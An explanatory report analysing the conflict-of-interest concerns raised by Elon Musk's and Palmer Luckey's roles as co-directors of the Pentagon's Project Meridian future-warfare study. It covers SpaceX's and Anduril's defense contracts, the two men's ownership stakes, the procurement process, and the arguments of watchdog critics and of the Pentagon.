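# Conflict-of-interest concerns over Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey leading the Pentagon's Project Meridian

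## What Project Meridian is and who leads it

"Project Meridian: The Future of Warfare" is a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the US military will need in future wars. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it on 30 September 2026 and chose three men from outside the government to lead it: Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and satellite company SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. Their findings are due on 28 January 2027.

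Most of the argument about the study concerns its leaders. Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's Anduril hold large Pentagon contracts and make the kinds of equipment the study may recommend buying. Ethics specialists and watchdog groups therefore question whether the two men can advise on the future US arsenal without in effect advising the government to buy from their companies.

### The order of 30 September

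Hegseth gave the order in a memorandum to the Pentagon's leadership. Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, later attached the memorandum to a lawsuit, and their *Complaint* (2026) quotes its central passage. The Meridian group must study "the battlefields of the future", identify the weapons and technologies troops will need to dominate them, and propose "actionable solutions to start developing, testing and fielding these capabilities". The goal is "overmatch", a military term for an advantage so large that an opponent cannot hope to fight on equal terms.

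The last part of that task matters most for the ethics question. It requires the study to propose things to develop, test and field, rather than only describe threats, and someone will be paid to do that work.

The project's scope seems wide enough to include almost any weapon. According to *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hegseth's memorandum lists artificial intelligence, autonomy (machines that act with little or no human control), directed energy (such as lasers and microwave weapons), robotics and biotechnology as the fields that will change how armies fight. The Pentagon's announcement promised to cover every future domain of war, "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier" (the region between the Earth and the Moon).

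Hegseth also told the Joint Staff (the officers who support the country's most senior military adviser) and every branch of the armed forces to be ready to connect their own research on future warfare to the project. Stanciuc does not say how much of that research the co-directors will see. This matters because a contractor who learns what the services are planning has information that its competitors lack.

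The results will consist of an unclassified report for the public and a classified annex. Outsiders will be able to read the general case for a technology, but perhaps not the details about who could supply it.

### The launch at Quantico

Hegseth announced the study on the day of the memorandum, in what the Pentagon billed as a "State of the Force" address at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. He spoke to several hundred junior officers and enlisted troops, according to The Straits Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026), and much of the speech dealt with culture-war issues and complaints about the news media.

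Meridian was one of six initiatives announced in the speech. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news item based on the Pentagon's release, lists the others: an Autonomous Warfare Command, new cadet programmes at five universities, a plan to make bases in the United States more self-sufficient, a competition to host a very large new base, and an Office of Religious Affairs.

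The Autonomous Warfare Command is to become a full combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from all the services, under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027. Meridian's report should arrive eight months earlier. If the report recommends more autonomous weapons, the Pentagon will already be building an organisation to use them.

Hegseth introduced the leaders as "three of our nation's best minds". A passage from the speech, quoted by Demarest (2026) in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*, suggests why they were chosen. In it, Hegseth described American innovators and technologists as an advantage that the country's adversaries do not have. The argument has some merit, because the people who know most about building drones, rockets and military software tend to work for the companies that sell them, and a panel without such people might recommend things that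 nobody can make.

### The three co-directors

Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. SpaceX launches many of the satellites on which US national security depends. Musk has advised this administration before, through its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). He left in 2025 and then fell out publicly with President Trump. The two have since reconciled, and Demarest counts Meridian as Musk's first official advisory role since the feud.

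Luckey designed the Oculus virtual reality headset as a teenager, sold his company to Facebook and became a billionaire. He then co-founded Anduril, which set out to bring the speed of a Silicon Valley start-up to the arms industry. Anduril supplies the Pentagon with jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones. The watchdog groups say Luckey and Musk both lead, and have stakes in, major defence contractors.

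Gingrich, who is 83, was the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives in the 1990s and ran for president in 2012, when he promised a permanent American base on the Moon. He has warned for years about an attack with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics. Waldman (2026), in *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*, an opinion piece hostile to all three men, criticises Gingrich's judgement on war and contrasts him with Luckey, "an actual defense contractor". The concern about company revenue therefore centres on Musk and Luckey.

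### Who runs the study day to day

Emil Michael, under secretary of defense for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, is the Pentagon official responsible for the project. According to the Pentagon's release, he is to facilitate it. Under Hegseth's memorandum, he is to commission the study through a partner organisation, which Hegseth did not name there.

In December 2025 Michael told reporters that he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs" flourish (Palantir sells data-analysis software to the military). The remark shows admiration for the companies Musk and Luckey run, and critics could take it as a sign of favour. But Michael was also wishing for more companies that might compete with those two, so the remark proves little about how he will treat Musk's and Luckey's advice.

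The partner is MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. On 2 October, two days after the speech, MITRE announced that it had been commissioned to lead the project and named Musk, Luckey and Gingrich as co-directors. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), which collects the public statements on the case, also reports the Pentagon's account that a MITRE centre will manage the study and write the final report. A Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest.

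These descriptions are not quite consistent. Hegseth said in his speech that the three men lead the study. MITRE announced that it leads the study itself, with the three men as co-directors, and the spokesperson said the recommendations are MITRE's. If MITRE's analysts decide what goes into the report, Musk and Luckey are well-known advisers, but if the analysts mostly write up what the co-directors want, MITRE's name on the report offers little protection against conflicts of interest. None of the statements makes clear who decides when a co-director and an analyst disagree.

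Musk and Luckey's legal status, which determines the rules they must follow, is also unclear. The Pentagon did not tell NPR whether they are contractors or special government employees. Special government employees are engaged for at most 130 days in any 365-day period and must follow most federal ethics laws in full or modified form.

### The other members and the meetings

A larger group supports the co-directors. Hegseth's memorandum calls for "top technologists, innovators, business leaders, policy makers, and national security experts", and Stanciuc describes a team drawn from universities, policy work and industry.

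*New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee*, a 2 November press release from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says that more than a dozen members of the team besides Musk and Luckey have substantial financial interests in its recommendations. That would bring the total to at least fifteen. The complaint also alleges that the group has no countervailing voices, meaning nobody whose role is to press the costs and dangers of relying on AI in war. POGO is one of the groups suing the Pentagon, so it has reason to describe the panel unfavorably. Still, if its count of members with financial interests is wrong, the Pentagon could rebut it with a list.

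The group first met on 30 September, the day of the speech, and the Pentagon posted a photograph of the meeting on X. By 2 November it had met at least twice, according to the complaint. POGO's 17 November release, *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, states that the group met behind closed doors and had published no records of its activities, deliberations or recommendations.

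### What the study can and cannot do

Meridian can make recommendations, but neither it nor its co-directors can award contracts. Under US procurement rules, only a contracting officer, a government official with written authority to sign contracts, can commit the Pentagon to buy something. For a recommendation to lead to a sale, the Pentagon must accept it and ask for funds, Congress must grant them, and a company must then win the work, often against competitors.

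The study's advice isn't binding, which some descriptions of it ignore, but it could still matter a lot to companies that make drones or satellites. The watchdog groups put the Pentagon's budget at $1.5 trillion, so shifting even 1% of it towards those products would redirect $15 billion.

Hegseth said at Quantico that Meridian "is not about developing new strategies or new policies" and that its purpose is to "identify the domains that we must conquer, and capabilities we must master". This narrower scope strengthens the conflict-of-interest concern, though he may have meant it to make the study sound modest. Advice on grand strategy, such as whether the United States should keep troops in Europe, is several steps removed from any one company's sales. A list of capabilities to master is much closer to a list of things to buy, and two of the three people leading the study own stakes in companies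 that sell to the military.

### Conflict of interest and recusal

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could influence, or appear to influence, how they carry out a public duty. They can have a conflict and still act properly. Ethics rules exist partly because outsiders usually cannot tell whether someone with a conflict has acted properly.

Suppose a town's school needs a new roof, and a school board member owns a roofing company that has bid for the job. If she votes on which company gets it, she has an *actual* conflict, because she could profit from her vote. If the bidder is instead her oldest friend and she stands to gain nothing, she has an *apparent* conflict, because parents who learn of the friendship may reasonably doubt that she judged the bids on their merits. That doubt can damage trust in the decision even if the decision was right.

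The usual remedy is *recusal*, which means that the board member leaves the room, takes no part in the discussion and does not vote. Recusal only works if it also covers informal conversations, because a board member who skips the vote after a week of telephoning her colleagues about the matter has not stayed out of it.

Meridian resembles a third version of the story. Before asking for bids, the board asks the roofer to chair a committee on what kind of roof the school will need for the next fifty years. She recommends metal, which her company installs. Her advice gives her company an advantage in the later bidding, even though she has not voted on any contract, other companies can still bid, and metal may be the best choice. A rule that only keeps her from voting on the contract comes too late to prevent that advantage.

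Recusal is also harder to apply at this early stage. The roofer can easily skip a vote on one contract, but she would struggle to chair a committee on roofs without discussing them. Luckey would have the same difficulty withdrawing from every discussion of autonomous weapons, as would Musk with space. Hegseth presumably picked them for their expertise in those subjects.

### Timeline, September to early December 2026

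- **30 September:** Hegseth signs the memorandum, announces Project Meridian at Quantico and names its three leaders. The group meets for the first time.
- **2 October:** MITRE announces that it will lead the study, with Musk, Luckey and Gingrich as co-directors.
- **2 November:** Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and POGO sue the Pentagon, Hegseth and Michael in federal court in Washington over the study's secrecy and membership. By this date the group has met at least twice.
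- **16 November:** The three groups ask the court to halt the study and to order the Pentagon to preserve its records.
- **5 December:** The study reaches day 66 of 120, with 54 days left before the deadline of 28 January 2027.

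## What SpaceX and Anduril sell to the Pentagon and could gain from the study

Forster (2026), in *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing*, reports that the watchdog groups suing over Meridian put SpaceX's defense contracts at roughly $8 billion and Anduril's at around $25 billion. Anduril's total seems to consist mostly of money the Pentagon may spend over the next decade, and SpaceX's of satellites and launches the Pentagon has already ordered, so it is probably misleading to conclude that Luckey's company has three times as much at stake as Musk's.

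### Ceilings and obligations

A contract's *ceiling* is the most the government may pay over the contract's life. An *obligation* is money the government has legally committed. If a town hires a plumber for up to $50,000 of repairs over five years and then orders a $2,000 boiler repair, the ceiling is $50,000 and the obligation is $2,000. The plumber can truthfully advertise a $50,000 contract even though the town may never order another repair.

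A contract's full value can be much larger than the amount the Pentagon has obligated. Anduril has a $100 million contract for an "edge data mesh", software that lets units near the front share data. The Pentagon obligated $33 million at the start, according to Defense Daily, and the contract runs through November 2028. The Pentagon seems to obligate a larger share of SpaceX's launch orders at the start. In December 2025, SpaceX received an order worth up to $254.8 million to launch satellites for the Space Development Agency. HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract data, lists $94.8 million of it as backlog. If backlog there means money not yet obligated, the Pentagon had already obligated about $160 million.

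A company books obligated money as revenue only as it does the work, so a satellite order from 2026 may still be adding to its revenue in 2028.

### SpaceX's contracts

SpaceX won two very large satellite awards within a week in May 2026. In one of them, on 26 May, the Space Force gave it $2.29 billion for the Space Data Network Backbone, a group of low-orbit satellites that will carry data between sensors and weapons. The company must deliver a working prototype by the end of 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX wins $2.29B to speed Space Force’s LEO communications ‘backbone’* (2026). The satellites are based on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink internet service.

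Three days later came $4.16 billion for satellites that find and follow aircraft and other airborne threats, a job that radar planes have traditionally done. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*, the official announcement, projects a first constellation by 2028. (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts* (2026) gives the dates of both awards.)

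On 29 July the Space Force announced $1.6 billion for 18 launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026). The rockets will carry satellites that track airborne objects and relay data, the same two jobs that the May awards cover. SpaceX can therefore earn money from both building and launching satellites if the Pentagon decides to put a military sensor network in orbit.

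The July launches are also the best documented of the large awards. Follow the Grift is an openly opinionated advocacy site, but its *Space Force launch order, July 2026 ($1.16 billion)* (2026) takes its numbers from USAspending, the government's public spending database. The database lists $1,155,448,697 obligated for the largest of the three July orders, and the three together match the announced $1.6 billion. Follow the Grift also lists smaller Space Force launch orders to SpaceX of $182 million in April 2025 and $174 million in January 2026.

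| Date | Company | Purpose | Announced value or ceiling | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anduril | Protecting Marine Corps bases from small drones | $642 million over ten years | Unknown |
| December 2025 | SpaceX | Launches for the Space Development Agency | $254.8 million | About $160 million, inferred from backlog |
| March 2026 | Anduril | Army agreement for software, hardware and services | $20 billion over up to ten years | Unknown |
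| 26 May 2026 | SpaceX | Space Data Network Backbone | $2.29 billion | Unknown |
| 29 May 2026 | SpaceX | Satellites that track aircraft | $4.16 billion | Unknown |
| 28 July 2026 | SpaceX | 18 launches | $1.6 billion | About $1.6 billion |

### Anduril's contracts

In March 2026 the Army combined more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements for Anduril's products into one agreement, the company's biggest. The Army can use it to place orders quickly as needs arise, for five years with an option for five more. The agreement has a ceiling of $20 billion but does not commit the Army to spending that amount.

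Anduril's most prominent product is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted fighters, a type the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In 2024, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics, a long-established drone maker, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build the first batch of prototypes.

### Where the $8 billion and the $25 billion come from

The $8 billion figure for SpaceX appeared over the summer. On 4 August the company reported more than $6 billion in multiyear Starshield contracts from the US government, mostly from the two May awards (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 24 August an investor article, *SpaceX Has Already Won More Than $8 Billion From Golden Dome* (Ehsan, 2026), gave the higher figure for Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system. After Hegseth's speech, *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons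 To Build* (Tiarsmith, 2026) used $8 billion for SpaceX's 2026 defense contracts in general, as the watchdogs do.

The two May awards and the July launches add up to $8.05 billion, which is probably where the $8 billion figure comes from. The launches would explain the gap between that figure and the $6 billion in Starshield contracts, but this is inferred from the arithmetic. If so, $8 billion understates SpaceX's military business, because it leaves out everything signed before 2026 and anything classified. It may also overstate the money committed so far, because the obligations on the two satellite awards are unknown. Follow the Grift's default total for Musk, which includes NASA orders, is only $5.06 billion.

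Anduril's $25 billion is harder to trace because Forster attributes it to the watchdogs without giving a breakdown. The total may combine the $20 billion Army agreement with smaller contracts. If so, about four-fifths of it is a spending ceiling that the Army may never reach.

The two headline figures can't be compared directly, so they don't show that Luckey has the bigger conflict. Spread evenly over ten years, the Army's ceiling comes to $2 billion a year, while SpaceX's $8 billion is due to pay for satellites and launches over roughly the next two years. A fair comparison would use the obligations to each company over the same period, but that information isn't public for the largest awards.

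### What Musk and Luckey own

Musk controls SpaceX. Before the company sold shares to the public in June, its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, mostly through a class of shares with ten votes each.

His share of the company's value is smaller, and published figures differ, though the difference hardly matters to the question of self-interest. The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put it at about 42% in April. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) valued his stake at more than $635 billion when the company was worth $1.25 trillion, which implies 51%. Both figures predate the share sale, which will have diluted his stake somewhat.

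If a Meridian recommendation eventually brought SpaceX an extra $1 billion in sales and the company kept a tenth of that as profit, Musk's share of the profit would be $42 million to $51 million, less than 0.01% of the value of his stake. He is arguably too rich for this to sway him. SpaceX also has many customers besides the Pentagon. US government agencies, including NASA, supplied a fifth of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (Washington Technology, 2026). *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that revenue has since grown to $14.6 billion in a single quarter, with AI now ahead of Starlink.

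I don't think the argument fully works. Investors value SpaceX on the growth they expect, so a new line of military business could add much more to its market value than one year's profit from that business. Musk may also want SpaceX to succeed for reasons that have little to do with his wealth. Still, SpaceX's shares fell 1.85% the day after Hegseth named Musk, and Tiarsmith found nothing to connect the fall with the appointment.

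Less is known about Luckey's stake, because Anduril is a private company and does not have to publish its owners' shares. Anduril makes weapons and has no equivalent of Starlink's 12 million subscribers, so a shift in Pentagon spending could change its prospects far more than SpaceX's. Relative to his wealth, Luckey may well have a stronger interest than Musk in what the study recommends.

### xAI is now part of SpaceX

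SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, effective 2 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) describes xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. Any profits from xAI's Pentagon work therefore belong to SpaceX, even if the contracts stay in xAI's name.

That work began with an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received agreements of the same size. In February 2026 xAI reportedly agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. The sums are modest for a business that took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The merger matters more because it lets SpaceX sell the Pentagon satellites that collect data, the network that carries it and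 an AI model to interpret it. Any of these might appear in Meridian's report.

### From a recommendation to a purchase

If the report recommended a much larger network of military communications satellites and several hundred more uncrewed wingmen, SpaceX and Anduril would each have a product to sell. But many other people would have to agree before either company received any money.

An adviser has the most influence while the study is still a draft, because its wording can favour one supplier without naming it. "Communications that survive an attack" could mean undersea cables, high-altitude aircraft or a few hardened satellites, but "thousands of linked satellites in low orbit by 2029" describes something SpaceX already does and few others can. Similarly, "more air power" could include piloted fighters, while "large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft" excludes them.

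The military must next turn the idea into a *requirement*, a formal statement of what it needs. Hegseth scrapped the old system of joint approval in August 2025, so the services now approve most of their own requirements. The Space Force would write the one for satellites and the Air Force the one for aircraft. Musk and Luckey have no vote on either, but staff officers may quote their study, because citing work that the defense secretary commissioned is a convenient way to justify a new requirement.

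The Space Data Network shows how a product can shape a requirement. Its Backbone began as MILNET, a project built around SpaceX's Starshield. SpaceX won the contract in May, months before Meridian existed, and Breaking Defense found the contract's size surprising but not the choice of winner. SpaceX can influence what the Space Force wants without Musk on an advisory panel, which makes the panel less decisive than some critics suggest. It also means that Musk advises on a field where his company already has a head start.

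Any requirement also needs funding: the services propose amounts, the defense secretary settles the Pentagon's request and the White House approves it. Tiarsmith suggests that Meridian could shape purchases under the $59.7 billion space budget for fiscal 2027, but that seems optimistic because fiscal 2027 began the day after Hegseth's speech and the study will finish four months into it. The request for fiscal 2028 is due by 1 February 2027, four days after Meridian's deadline, so officials will have settled most of it before they read the report. Unless they amend that request or pick up ideas from the co-directors beforehand, the report can't fully influence a budget until fiscal 2029.

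Funding can grow quickly once the Pentagon embraces a program. The fiscal 2026 budget included $277 million for MILNET, and the Space Force requested $3.1 billion for the Backbone for 2027, about eleven times as much. The May agreement was worth eight times the 2026 amount, so SpaceX presumably depends on later budgets for most of that money.

Congress then decides whether to grant the funds. Its committees can cut a program, add to it or attach conditions, and members care about factories in their own districts. Musk and Luckey's position as advisers counts least at this step, although their companies can lobby and a friendly member can cite the report at a hearing. The Space Force planned to fund the Backbone in 2027 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. If Congress agrees, opponents will have less leverage than they would over an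 ordinary spending bill.

Once it has the money, the Pentagon has to choose a supplier. Officials write the terms of the competition, companies bid and a contracting officer signs the award. Neither co-director takes part, and in theory a rival can win. The protection this offers depends on how many rivals there are.

SpaceX may have no competition in launch. The Space Force opens orders like the July one to several approved companies, but USAspending records a single offer for the largest, and HigherGov shows one bid for the December 2025 order. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Gives SpaceX $4.2B for Satellites to Track Airborne Targets* calls SpaceX's position in US launch a near-monopoly. If Meridian recommends more satellites of any kind, SpaceX will probably launch many of them, whoever builds them.

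The competition to sell wingmen is closer. General Atomics has a comparable aircraft, and the larger manufacturers that lost in 2024 can try again, so Luckey couldn't be confident that a recommendation to buy more wingmen would benefit Anduril. But the Army can order products covered by its agreement with Anduril directly, so the usual competition, which should do the most to reduce an adviser's influence, may never take place.

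A company's advantages can also outlast the award. In September the Space Force gave SpaceX design authority over the Backbone's architecture, according to SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority* (2026). A company that helps decide how a network fits together may be able to make it easier or harder for competitors to join later.

### How the study's subjects match the companies' products

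The table sets subjects that fall within Meridian's wide scope beside what each company sells, with the main rivals.

| Subject | SpaceX | Anduril | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and military satellites | Large contracts | None of the contracts above | Blue Origin, United Launch Alliance, Rocket Lab |
| Golden Dome missile defense | $6.45 billion in satellite awards | Makes interceptors | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman |
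| Autonomous aircraft and drone swarms | Entered a Pentagon contest | Wingmen and counter-drone systems | General Atomics, Boeing |
| AI for military networks | Grok, through xAI | Data-sharing software | OpenAI, Google, Palantir |
| Directed energy and biotechnology | None of the contracts above | None of the contracts above | Other specialist firms |

The match is close in most rows but not all. A study designed only to enrich the two companies would have little reason to include biotechnology. But the report's writers can choose how much space to give each subject, and the two men know most about the fields in which their companies sell.

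SpaceX's clearest documented interest is in Golden Dome. The Next Web puts the program's cost at $185 billion and calculated in May that SpaceX's $6.45 billion in awards exceeded those of all the other contractors combined. The Space Force says it wants many suppliers. "We will not leverage any one single provider," Colonel Ryan Frazier, its acting head of space sensing purchases, told DefenseScoop (2026) and other outlets in a statement about the aircraft-tracking satellites.

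It has partly kept that promise. The pool of approved suppliers includes other companies, whose names the government withholds for security reasons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Space Force Awards SpaceX $4.16 Billion for Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Constellation*. The Space Force has since awarded three more contracts for the program, worth $615 million in total, Aviation Week's *Pentagon Awards More Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Contracts* (2026) reported. Even if rivals won all three, SpaceX would have 87% of the money announced. A recommendation to expand the program could help the rivals catch up or secure SpaceX's lead, depending on how the Space Force divides the next awards.

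Anduril's clearest interest is in autonomy, because the commander of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command will presumably ask for more of the machines Anduril makes. Most combatant commands tell the services what equipment they need, and the services buy it. But Special Operations Command has its own purchasing powers, and if Hegseth gives the new command similar ones, a recommendation could lead to a contract with fewer people in between. General Atomics and other drone makers would also benefit from the extra demand. Companies that depend on piloted aircraft, as Lockheed Martin largely does, would probably lose business unless they win a share of the uncrewed work.

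The two companies' interests can spread quickly. In February, Bloomberg Government reported that SpaceX and xAI had entered a secretive Pentagon contest to control drone swarms (groups of drones that coordinate their own movements) by voice. This was a new direction for Musk, who had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people". The interest is weaker than in launch, where the Pentagon has already committed the money, because entering a contest doesn't guarantee a contract. But Musk's company has now tried to enter Luckey's line of business. The co-directors may therefore be competitors on some subjects, which would give each a reason to object if the other pushed his own product.

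Some possible gains are further off. SpaceX told investors in June that it expects to begin deploying satellites that run AI computations in orbit as early as 2028 and wants to establish a presence on the Moon. The Pentagon has no announced contract with the company for either. A report that called for military computing in orbit, or for a larger American presence around the Moon, could still help create a market that SpaceX is already spending money to develop.

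## What the critics said and how the Pentagon answered

Public criticism of the appointments started within a week of Hegseth's speech. On 6 October NPR published *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, by Katie McQue and Tom Bowman. The article included comments from unnamed current and former officials and from Richard Painter, a University of Minnesota law professor who was the chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House.

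A Pentagon spokesperson told NPR in a written statement that MITRE is responsible for the recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Pentagon did not explain the two men's legal status. According to The Dispute Index, neither Anduril nor SpaceXAI, Musk's company, responded to NPR's questions about potential conflicts.

The spokesperson's statement is the Pentagon's main public response to the conflict-of-interest concerns. It addresses some of the objections fairly well and others hardly at all.

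The most persistent critics are the three groups that later sued, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, and they have strong views about military spending. According to their complaint, POGO began in 1981 as the Project on Military Procurement and went on to expose the Pentagon's $436 hammers and $7,600 coffee makers; Public Citizen studies the dangers of AI weapons and thinks people overestimate how well high-tech systems such as Golden Dome will work; and CREW uses government records to investigate officials' ethics. Public Citizen, at least, would probably oppose much of what Meridian is likely to recommend even if nobody on the panel owned any shares.

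### Steering the study towards their own products

Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, has objected on both policy and ethical grounds. In POGO's press release of 2 November, he predicted that Musk and Luckey would recommend far more spending on AI weapons, which he thinks would make the world more dangerous and take money from domestic needs. Two weeks later, in another POGO release, he called the arrangement "self-dealing".

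Only the self-dealing charge is about a conflict of interest. If Luckey sold all his Anduril shares, he would presumably still recommend drones and Weissman would still disagree with him, but it would be much harder to accuse Luckey of recommending them for the money.

The conflict-of-interest charge doesn't depend on Luckey being insincere. Waldman wrote that Luckey wants American defense to go in a direction that "just happens to be in his economic interest", which hints at a cynical motive. But people who believe that drones will decide future wars start drone companies, so the belief may well have come before the money. Even so, someone who has staked a fortune on an idea will find it hard to notice evidence against it. A study of future warfare ought to consider, for instance, whether an enemy's jamming could ground most of a drone fleet.

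The Pentagon's answer is strongest on this point. If MITRE's analysts really decide the recommendations, Luckey can argue for drones, but people with no shares in Anduril will judge whether he is right.

Isabel Munilla, POGO's interim executive director, evidently doesn't accept the spokesperson's account of who writes the study's recommendations. On 17 November she described the companies that stand to profit as the ones "writing recommendations for how we spend taxpayer money". The finished report may not settle the disagreement, because readers can't tell from it who suggested which paragraph. Drafts and meeting notes could show this, which helps explain why the groups want the Pentagon to preserve them.

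Some of the criticism is overstated. Donald Sherman, CREW's president, said Meridian has a "unique ability" to advise the Pentagon in secret to give its members' companies "a ton of money". But contractors routinely advise the Pentagon in private, mostly through sales pitches that officials know to discount. Meridian is unusual because the defense secretary asked for the advice and will receive it as an official study. A staff officer who would doubt a claim in an Anduril brochure may find it harder to dismiss in a report that Hegseth commissioned.

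Sherman also called Musk the president's "largest political benefactor". The worry is that the administration might favour Musk out of gratitude, whatever the study recommends, and MITRE could not prevent that. Sherman offered no evidence in the statement that gratitude explains the appointment, and Musk's record in building rockets would explain it just as well.

The watchdogs also worry that the Pentagon could influence its advisers. In *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee*, a Federal News Network report, Obis (2026) quotes their argument that the members are "materially invested in staying in the DoD's good graces" because they want to keep receiving its money. An adviser who fears losing business may not tell Hegseth that an idea he favours is bad.

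The more realistic danger may be that Luckey will confirm what Hegseth already thinks about drones, rather than steer him towards them, with few people involved who have any reason to ask whether he is right. Hegseth has already made up his mind, judging by the speech reported in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026). He compared expensive missiles to bolts of lightning and said the military also needs "steady wind and rain", meaning masses of cheap, expendable autonomous machines.

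### Early access to plans and the advantage over rivals

The watchdogs' press releases focus on the study's future recommendations. The information Musk and Luckey gain while working on it could be just as valuable to their companies, because Hegseth told the military services to be ready to connect their own research to the project.

An Air Force team might conclude, for example, that the next uncrewed aircraft will need twice the range of today's. If Luckey hears this in November, and General Atomics first reads it in a formal requirement a year later, Anduril will have had an extra year to redesign its aircraft. Luckey could gain from this without recommending anything. He might not intend to use the information, but he can't forget it when he goes back to work at Anduril.

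The advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because large contractors already know a lot about what the military wants. SpaceX helps design the Space Data Network, so it probably knows more about that network's future than most officers. Musk would gain more in a field where his company is new, such as drone swarms. Small firms that have no regular contact with the Pentagon's planners probably have the most to lose.

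Obis says the group held its second meeting on 1 October, the day after its first. Two meetings in the study's first two days leave little time for detailed briefings on secret research. But the co-directors can also read papers and take phone calls outside meetings, and the public doesn't know what the services have shared with them since.

The Pentagon's answer is also open to question because both meetings took place before MITRE announced, on 2 October, that it would lead the study. MITRE may have started work before the announcement, but nobody has shown that its safeguards were in place when the members first met.

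Publishing the unclassified report should narrow the information gap between the co-directors' companies and their rivals, because General Atomics can read it on the same day as everyone else. It won't help with the classified annex, unless the Pentagon shows that to rivals with the right clearances. It also won't help with anything the co-directors heard that isn't in either document.

### A panel without sceptics

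Other members also have business interests. Obis names Safra Catz, executive vice chair of the board of the software company Oracle; Rick Smith, chief executive of Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras; and Bob Smith, a board member at Parsons, an engineering company that works for the Pentagon. According to the watchdogs, 19 of the 21 members work in the private sector.

By POGO's count, at least 15 of the 21 members have substantial financial interests in the outcome. That is better evidence of conflicts of interest than the figure of 19, because a private-sector job isn't itself a conflict.

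The panel members share an interest in how much new technology the Pentagon buys, because nearly all of their companies would benefit if it moved money there from soldiers, ships and barracks. A defender of the panel might argue that so many interests will cancel out, and they probably will when the question is whose product to buy. Musk has no reason to let Luckey write Anduril's aircraft into the report, and Catz has no reason to let Musk do the same for Grok.

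The watchdogs wrote in their complaint that the members either have money at stake or are "dedicated to aggressive military action". They want to include people who would argue the opposite case. Hegseth asked in his memorandum for people from several professions, which is something like a reply, but technologists and policy makers could easily agree that the Pentagon should buy more drones.

In late October POGO wrote to Hegseth and Michael, asking them to give one of its representatives a seat on the panel. Scott Amey, its general counsel, told Obis that POGO never got a response. The letter may also have had a legal purpose, because it came only days before the lawsuit and a refusal could help POGO show that the panel's make-up harmed it. Still, the request was modest. POGO could have offered someone like William Hartung, its defense budget specialist, who has written three books on military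 contracting. One sceptic among 22 members would lose every vote, but he could ask what a weapon costs and how often it failed in testing, and tell the public if nobody answered.

There is a reasonable case against giving him the seat. A critic who objects to the whole effort could slow it down without improving it. Hegseth asked which technologies the military will need, and a group that spends its 120 days arguing over whether AI weapons are a good idea may never work out which ones work well.

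But questions about cost and reliability aren't political, and somebody should ask them. Munilla complains of weapons that "overpromise and underdeliver". She is criticizing the weapons industry of past decades, but Waldman points out that Anduril has also had plenty of setbacks in testing and deployment. Luckey is well placed to explain them, but he also has more reason than almost anyone to play them down.

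Former defense officials and experts on government contracting gave Turse a harsher warning about waste. They told him that Meridian and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command are both ripe for runaway spending, fraud and abuse. But the bleakest prediction he quotes, a former official's "fiasco financially", is about the command, not Meridian, which can't buy anything itself.

### What Musk and Luckey's roles are

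The question about Luckey's legal status is the narrowest objection and should be the easiest to answer. The Pentagon could say publicly whether he is a special government employee, a contractor or something else, such as an unpaid volunteer for MITRE. His status affects, among other things, whether he must report his finances to anyone.

No adversary would gain anything from knowing what sort of appointment Luckey holds, so secrecy is harder to defend here than for the classified annex or, perhaps, the notes of a meeting about weapons. The group first met on the day Hegseth announced it, so the lawyers may not have finished the paperwork when NPR asked. That would excuse a week's delay in answering, but The Dispute Index still had no answer to report on 3 November.

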